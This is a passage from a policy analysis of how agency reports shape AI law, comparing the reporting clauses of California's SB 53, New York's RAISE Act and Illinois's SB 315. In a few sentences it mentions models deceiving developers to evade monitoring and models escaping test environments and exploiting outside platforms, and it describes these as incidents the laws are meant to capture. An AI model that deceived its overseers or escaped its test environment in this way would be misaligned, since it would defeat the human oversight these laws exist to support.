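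The pandemic may be one reason, since all of 2020 would otherwise have been available for the work. Temporary commissions are also easy to abandon. Several officials usually have to appoint the members before work can start, and if they don't, there is no staff to complain and no agency head for a committee to call in. An established department that misses a deadline still exists and still owes the report.

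The Legislature regulated AI even without the missing report. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul later signed. A study from 2020 would have been badly out of date by then and might have been little help with models that nobody had yet built. The report's absence probably mattered in the years between, when New York's legislators had no assessment of their own to start from.

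### California's inventory of automated systems

California's inventory reached the Legislature, but no law followed. The Department of Technology first reported no high-risk systems. By the time the public learned there were six, a Senate committee had already held the main bill on the subject.

The bill may have failed because of its cost or the governor's views. Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a related bill, SB 892, so even a more accurate first inventory would not have led to a law unless he dropped his objections or legislators found a milder proposal.

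The department also relied on agencies to say whether their own systems were high-risk, a flaw that better timing could not have fixed. An agency that said yes was inviting scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Agencies may still have answered honestly, since the definition leaves room for disagreement about whether a system "assists" a decision. But legislators should have given the inventory's finding of zero less weight than they did, because it came from agencies that would bear the burden of any resulting law.

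### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The AI law that most openly credits a report came after a report that no legislature had ordered. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate developers of the largest AI models. Newsom wrote that safety protocols were needed but that any law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked for a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

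The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. In the act's opening findings, the Legislature says that the working group "has recommended sound principles" and cites the report by name (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

But Wiener had introduced SB 53 on January 7, more than five months before the report came out, and the Senate had already passed it 37 to 0. That early version dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, both of which had been in SB 1047. In July, about three weeks after the report, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The timing of these additions, which are the bill's main provisions, is the best evidence that the report affected the bill.

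It is weaker evidence that the report supplied the ideas. The table compares the two bills with the group's advice and is based mostly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required, along with specific safeguards such as the ability to shut a model down | Developers should disclose risks and what they do about them | Large developers must publish and follow their own plans |
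| Independent checks | Outside audits | Emphasised independent evaluation | No audits |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Consider covering more than violations of law | Protected, except contractors |
| Who is covered | Models above set levels of computing power and cost | Avoid generic thresholds based on the developer | Models above a level of computing power, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |

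SB 1047 had already covered most of the subjects in SB 53. The group's influence shows more in SB 53's approach, which is to make companies disclose their practices instead of dictating them. The final bill went against the group's advice or fell short of it on two points. Legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, and they kept a revenue threshold, raising it from $100 million to $500 million in response to objections.

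Both sides in the debate over SB 53 used the report. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report against the revenue threshold, because the group had warned that small companies can build risky models. Scholars call this symbolic use. It makes citations a poor measure of influence, since opponents could also have pointed to the report if SB 53 had failed.

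The committee's staff described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, but they also listed about a dozen recent changes that legislators had made to reduce opposition. Those changes alone could explain why the governor signed it. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

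In the model of default outcomes, suppose that California's starting point, no rule, is at 0 and Governor Newsom's ideal is at 3. He will then sign any bill up to 6. If SB 1047 was at 7 and SB 53 is at 5, he would have vetoed the first and signed the second without changing his mind. New York's legislators passed a broadly similar bill that June without a report of this kind from their governor, which also suggests that such a report was not essential.

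The report may also have mattered because Newsom had requested it. After the veto, Wiener could only guess at what Newsom would accept, an uncertainty that the model of default outcomes assumes away. With a report from the governor's own experts, legislators could tell roughly what he would sign. The report also gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill on a subject where he had just vetoed one, and a second veto would have rejected a bill based on advice he had asked for. Few agency reports have this advantage, because a governor who did not request a report has no particular stake in it and may never read it.

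The report probably shaped the content of SB 53 and made the governor more likely to sign it. But California might well have passed a similar law in 2025 without the report, since Wiener was persistent and Newsom had said in the veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

In most cases that ended in a new law, someone with influence over the agenda was already working on the subject when the decisive report arrived. Langevin and Stefanik had helped create the commission whose proposals they sponsored, Colorado's legislative leaders had been trying to fix their act for two years, and Wiener had a bill halfway through the Legislature. New York's commission had no identifiable champion of this kind. But an interested legislator is not enough, as the failure of California's bill on automated decisions shows.

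The faster cases also had a deadline or a bill that was going to pass anyway. Utah had a repeal date, Colorado had a start date, and the AI commission had an annual defence bill. The Sentencing Commission had none of these for its statutory proposals and waited fifteen years. SB 53 passed quickly without such a deadline, but the governor had asked for the advice himself.

These patterns fit the theory, but they come from well-known cases, and cases usually become well known because something happened. California agencies owed 867 reports in a little over eleven months of 2024. If only 1% of them led to a law, there would still be eight or nine successes, more than enough to fill a chapter with impressive examples. Failures are much harder to find, since a commission that never reports leaves almost nothing to write about.

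The same problem affects any conclusion about what the successful reports had in common. Reports that led to no new law may have had an interested sponsor and a convenient date just as often, but nobody has collected them to check.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. SB 53 shows that a report can help produce a law even if no statute required the report, and the cocaine reports show that Congress can eventually follow a report's advice without an expiry date to prompt it. New York's commission shows that a statutory deadline does not guarantee that anyone will write the report.

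## Which of these features the frontier AI transparency laws contain

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require state agencies to report to lawmakers every year, but none requires lawmakers to do anything with the reports, such as hold a hearing or respond. None of the three has an expiry date. They differ in what the agencies have to recommend, who receives the reports and how much an agency can change without a new statute.

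### California's SB 53

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, three agencies must report every year, starting January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must summarise what whistleblowers at AI companies have reported. Both are data reports with identifying details removed, and neither agency has to propose anything in them.

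Only the Department of Technology must make recommendations, and only about three definitions:

- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.
- A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to train one.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

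These definitions determine whom the law covers. The department must recommend "whether and how" to update them, so it may advise no change but must address the question. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour numbers such as computing power and revenue over a test of what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The department will therefore probably recommend keeping the present kind of threshold and consider only whether to change the figures.

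The mandate does not cover the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) counts in itself only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of a loss of control. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

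The first incident report could therefore list few incidents or none. Yet *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Like California's first inventory of high-risk automated systems, an incident report with few or no entries could mislead lawmakers.

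All three reports go to the Legislature as a whole under section 9795, the general delivery rule, so no committee is responsible for considering them. The two data reports also go to the governor. The recommendations don't, but the department works for the governor.

The California Office of Legislative Counsel's register gives no end date for the department's report and lists due dates up to 2039. Neither SB 53 nor the codified clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* expressly overrides California's usual four-year limit on reporting duties. It is unclear whether that limit would end the department's duty, but the register suggests that the Legislative Counsel does not think it would.

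SB 53 also calls for a single report on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, with recommendations on its funding and management. The register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the report as due on January 1, 2027, with no filing date. This part of SB 53 takes effect only if lawmakers appropriate money for it, so without that money the register will show a report as missing even though no one was required to submit it.

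### Progress on the first recommendations

The California Department of Technology set up an online form for comments on the three definitions and announced information sessions on how to use it. It said it would review only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, and might publish them with the senders' names. The register shows no filing yet, but the report is not due until January 1.

By then the comments will be at least seven months old. The department must also assess "recent evidence and developments", so it can use newer material. But the companies and researchers who commented in the spring will not have been able to respond to that material through the form.

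### New York's RAISE Act

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will report every year starting January 1, 2028. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the report to cover critical safety incidents, relevant developments, anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and "recommended updates to this article, if any".

Because of the words "if any", the New York office never has to recommend a change, whereas even a cautious department in California would have to defend the current definitions. But the New York office has far more scope, because it can propose changes to any part of the act, including the penalties and the definition of an incident.

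The RAISE Act's report goes to nine named officials: the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the Senate committee on internet and technology and the Assembly committee on science and technology. It is the only one of the three laws that sends its report to particular committees, which should help the report get noticed. A ranking member can raise the report's findings without waiting for the chair, but can't make the chair schedule a bill.

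The act does not require the office to publish the report. It also exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity" from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption appears in a passage about sharing incident reports with other agencies, so lawmakers probably did not mean it to cover the annual report. If the office read it literally, though, outside groups would need one of the nine recipients to share the report.

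The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the law its present form, lets the office make rules to implement the law. The office can also consider requiring developers to report or publish additional information, such as what happened after an incident. If the first year's incident reports contain too little detail, the office can ask for more without waiting for the legislature.

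New York's rulemaking power probably can't change whom the law covers. The act itself sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, the same as California's, and a power to implement the law is unlikely to include replacing those numbers. Rulemaking therefore reduces the need for new statutes on what developers disclose, but changing which developers must disclose would probably still take a new statute.

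The amending act also makes large frontier developers share the cost of running the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. This funding should make the report less likely to be late or missing for lack of staff, which is a risk for California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its reporting clause largely copies New York's. The state's emergency management agency must report on the same four subjects by January 1, 2029, and every year after. As in New York, the report must include recommended updates only "if any".

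The report goes to the General Assembly and the governor, and the act names no committee to receive it. Large developers pay for the act's administration, as in New York, but the agency gets no general power to make rules.

The first report will come two years after the act takes effect, which is a long time in this field. One reason may be that developers don't have to publish safety frameworks or hire independent auditors until 2028, so an earlier report would have little to cover. The audits may be more useful to lawmakers than the agency's report. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so some of the findings could be public months before the agency reports.

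An earlier Illinois bill, SB 3312 (the *AI Safety Measures Act*), was closer to California's law. It would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and standards and recommend updates. In May 2026 the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, so Illinois ended up with broader but optional recommendations.

SB 315 appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from the freedom of information law, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. An annual report could get this kind of error corrected with little opposition, but the agency does not have to report until 2029. Legislators could fix it sooner if someone pointed it out.

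### The three laws compared

A keyword search for these features in the statutes is misleading. The hearings mentioned in the New York and Illinois laws are for developers facing fines. The end date in SB 315, July 1, 2028, applies to an exemption for licence plate camera data, which is in a list that the act had to restate in full.

| Feature | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
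|---|---|---|---|
| First report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Recommendations | Required from one of three agencies | Optional | Optional |
| Scope of recommendations | Three definitions | Whole act | Whole act |
| Named committee | No | Leaders of two committees | No |
| Legislative hearing | No | No | No |
| Duty to respond | No | No | No |
| Expiry date | No | No | No |
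| Rulemaking power | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Yes, including new disclosure duties | No general power |
| Publication of the report | Online, under section 9795 | Not required by the act | Not required by the act |
| Funding | No dedicated source | Charges on large developers | Charges on large developers |

Some deadlines are firmer than others. California's Department of Technology must report "on or before" January 1, and Illinois's agency "by" that date. New York's office must produce reports "beginning" January 1, 2028, which could mean on that day or later that year. SB 53 also uses "beginning" for the incident report, so the Office of Emergency Services can report a little later than the date suggests.

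None of the laws requires the agency to draft a bill, although such drafts seem to help recommendations become law elsewhere. The omission matters least for California's Department of Technology, because if it recommends replacing 10²⁶ with another number, a legislator has almost nothing left to write. New York's and Illinois's agencies can propose more complicated changes, for which a draft would be more useful.

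### Updating the definitions without a new law

Under SB 53, the department can recommend a new computing threshold every January, but the old one stays in force until both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the law as "designed to evolve" and predicts that more models will cross the threshold over time. It is too optimistic in saying that "thresholds should keep pace" because of the yearly recommendations.

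A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations can become too broad or too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, it will cover more developers, including some well behind the frontier. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, it will miss some of those models. The Legislature anticipated the second problem in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

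California has considered letting officials make the updates. *SB 1047*, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a "covered model", subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The first regulations would have been due by January 1, 2027, the date when California will instead have advice on updating the definition.

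An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to adjust which developers the bill covered by issuing regulations. The California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology.

That history makes the report look partly like a face-saving mandate, in which people who wanted an agency to have a power accept a study instead. But there were good reasons to keep the decision with the Legislature. An official who can rewrite the definition can bring in companies that legislators deliberately left out. A company planning an expensive training run wants to know the rules before it starts, and new regulations each year would make that harder.

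Under SB 1047, a new definition would have applied unless lawmakers passed a bill to stop it, as with the US Sentencing Commission's changes to its guidelines. Under SB 53, the old definition applies unless lawmakers pass a bill to change it, as with the Commission's proposals for changing statutes.

### Whether lawmakers need a push

Judging by the State Auditor's record with the same Legislature, SB 53's recommendations have a fairly poor chance of becoming law, because no committee is responsible for them and nobody is required to respond.

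If state lawmakers ignore a recommendation, local governments can't try it out themselves. SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

Frontier AI, however, gets far more attention than most subjects of agency reports. In September 2026, before any agency had reported under SB 53, Newsom signed two more laws on checking AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

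New York changed its law even faster. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amending act in March 2026. Lawmakers replaced the text nine months before it was due to take effect, and no annual report prompted them to do so.

Some supporters of these laws see them as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could expose people to serious risks. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose report first set out this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,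 a think tank, also describes compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

These are sensible reasons to begin with disclosure, but they depend on lawmakers returning to the subject once the evidence has been collected. The missing features would matter most when lawmakers are less focused on AI. Lawmakers hardly need reminding now, but a small correction to a definition in 2031 might get much less attention, and by then the people who wrote these laws may have left office.

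### A report from outside SB 53

California lawmakers recently took up a report of recommendations on frontier AI quickly, but the report did not come from SB 53. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom asked about placing independent auditors inside AI labs, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not require any agency to review that definition.

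The report came out on November 18, two days after it was due at the governor's office. According to the Governor of California's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

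Nineteen days later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Washenko reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) that the bill would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

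Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 in *RTFB* and describes it as a tougher SB 53 with the computing threshold cut to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present level. Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It could limit both how much computing power companies use for AI research and how fast their models' capabilities advance. Mowshowitz thinks the two bills carry out the November report's recommendations and in places go further.

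Within three weeks, therefore, there were bills to carry out a report that no statute required. This is some evidence that a recommendation can make it into a bill without a required hearing or a duty to respond. But this report had advantages that the Department of Technology's may lack. The governor had asked for it, the Speaker of the Assembly co-authored AB 1, and the Attorney General is sponsoring both bills.

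The report's contribution is also hard to judge. Newsom's order had already named several of the main ideas in September, and 19 days is very little time to write two long bills, so legislators had probably started before the report came out. Neither bill has become law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a governor who did not request the report will decide whether to sign or veto them.

AB 1 may also make the department's first recommendations less useful. By January 1 the department must say whether to change the threshold, which AB 1 already proposes to cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. If the department also recommends 10²⁵, it will officially endorse the bill's proposal but add no new one. If it recommends keeping 10²⁶, AB 1's opponents will quote it. The department is part of the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November report, so it will probably avoid contradicting that report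 openly.

If the department recommends 10²⁵ and AB 1 passes, the recommendation would count as enacted in a simple tally, even though Bauer-Kahan would have proposed the change first and the report might have made no difference.

### Whether the laws should have had an expiry date

An expiry date would make lawmakers revisit these laws, but a company that opposes SB 53 could end it by persuading either house or the governor to refuse a renewal. Legislators could also hold up the renewal to get something unrelated, as happened with the Texas Medical Board and section 702.

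Letting SB 53 lapse would be worse than keeping an out-of-date threshold, because California would lose its incident reports and its protections for whistleblowers at AI companies until lawmakers agreed on a replacement. Even renewing a law can weaken it, as happened with Utah's AI act.

People who think these laws are mistaken will find an expiry date much more attractive, because supporters would then have to show that the laws were worth keeping. This is a reasonable position on rules for a technology that nobody can predict well, but it is an argument for reconsidering the whole law, and the annual reports are meant mainly to help keep it up to date.

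Lawmakers could have written SB 53 to pressure later legislators to revisit only its definitions. For example, the department's recommended threshold could have taken effect after a year unless the Legislature voted for a different one. This would not have put the rest of SB 53 at risk, but it would have revived the objection that officials should not decide whom the law covers. Companies might also have lobbied the department instead of the Legislature.

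None of the laws requires a hearing, which is harder to explain. The evidence that hearings lead to new law is weak, but a hearing would take a committee perhaps an afternoon a year and could not cause any of these laws to lapse. Committees may well choose to hold hearings anyway while AI is this prominent.

### What a federal law could change

Congress could prevent states from acting on the reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump's main spending bill in 2025 included a moratorium on state AI regulation, Government Technology reported, until the Senate removed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law is still in tension with the Trump administration's push to replace differing state laws with federal legislation.

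Governors in these states do not seem to expect a federal law soon. Newsom's order calls federal action "not forthcoming", and when Pritzker signed SB 315, the Daily Herald quoted him saying Congress and the President had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar. Both governors have a political interest in saying so.

A federal ban on state regulation would not necessarily end the reports. California's Department of Technology could still report each January how it would define a frontier model, but legislators could not put a new definition into effect. The reports would then be useful mainly to Congress or researchers.

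Federal rules could also affect the recommendations without overriding state law. SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress set its own threshold, the department would have much less to decide.

All three laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's, once the state agency has designated that rule. The federal rule need not require the developer to tell the state anything. New York therefore requires developers to send its office copies of their federal reports. California and Illinois do not, so their agencies could write annual summaries of incidents without hearing about most of them. This is less likely in Illinois, which accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.
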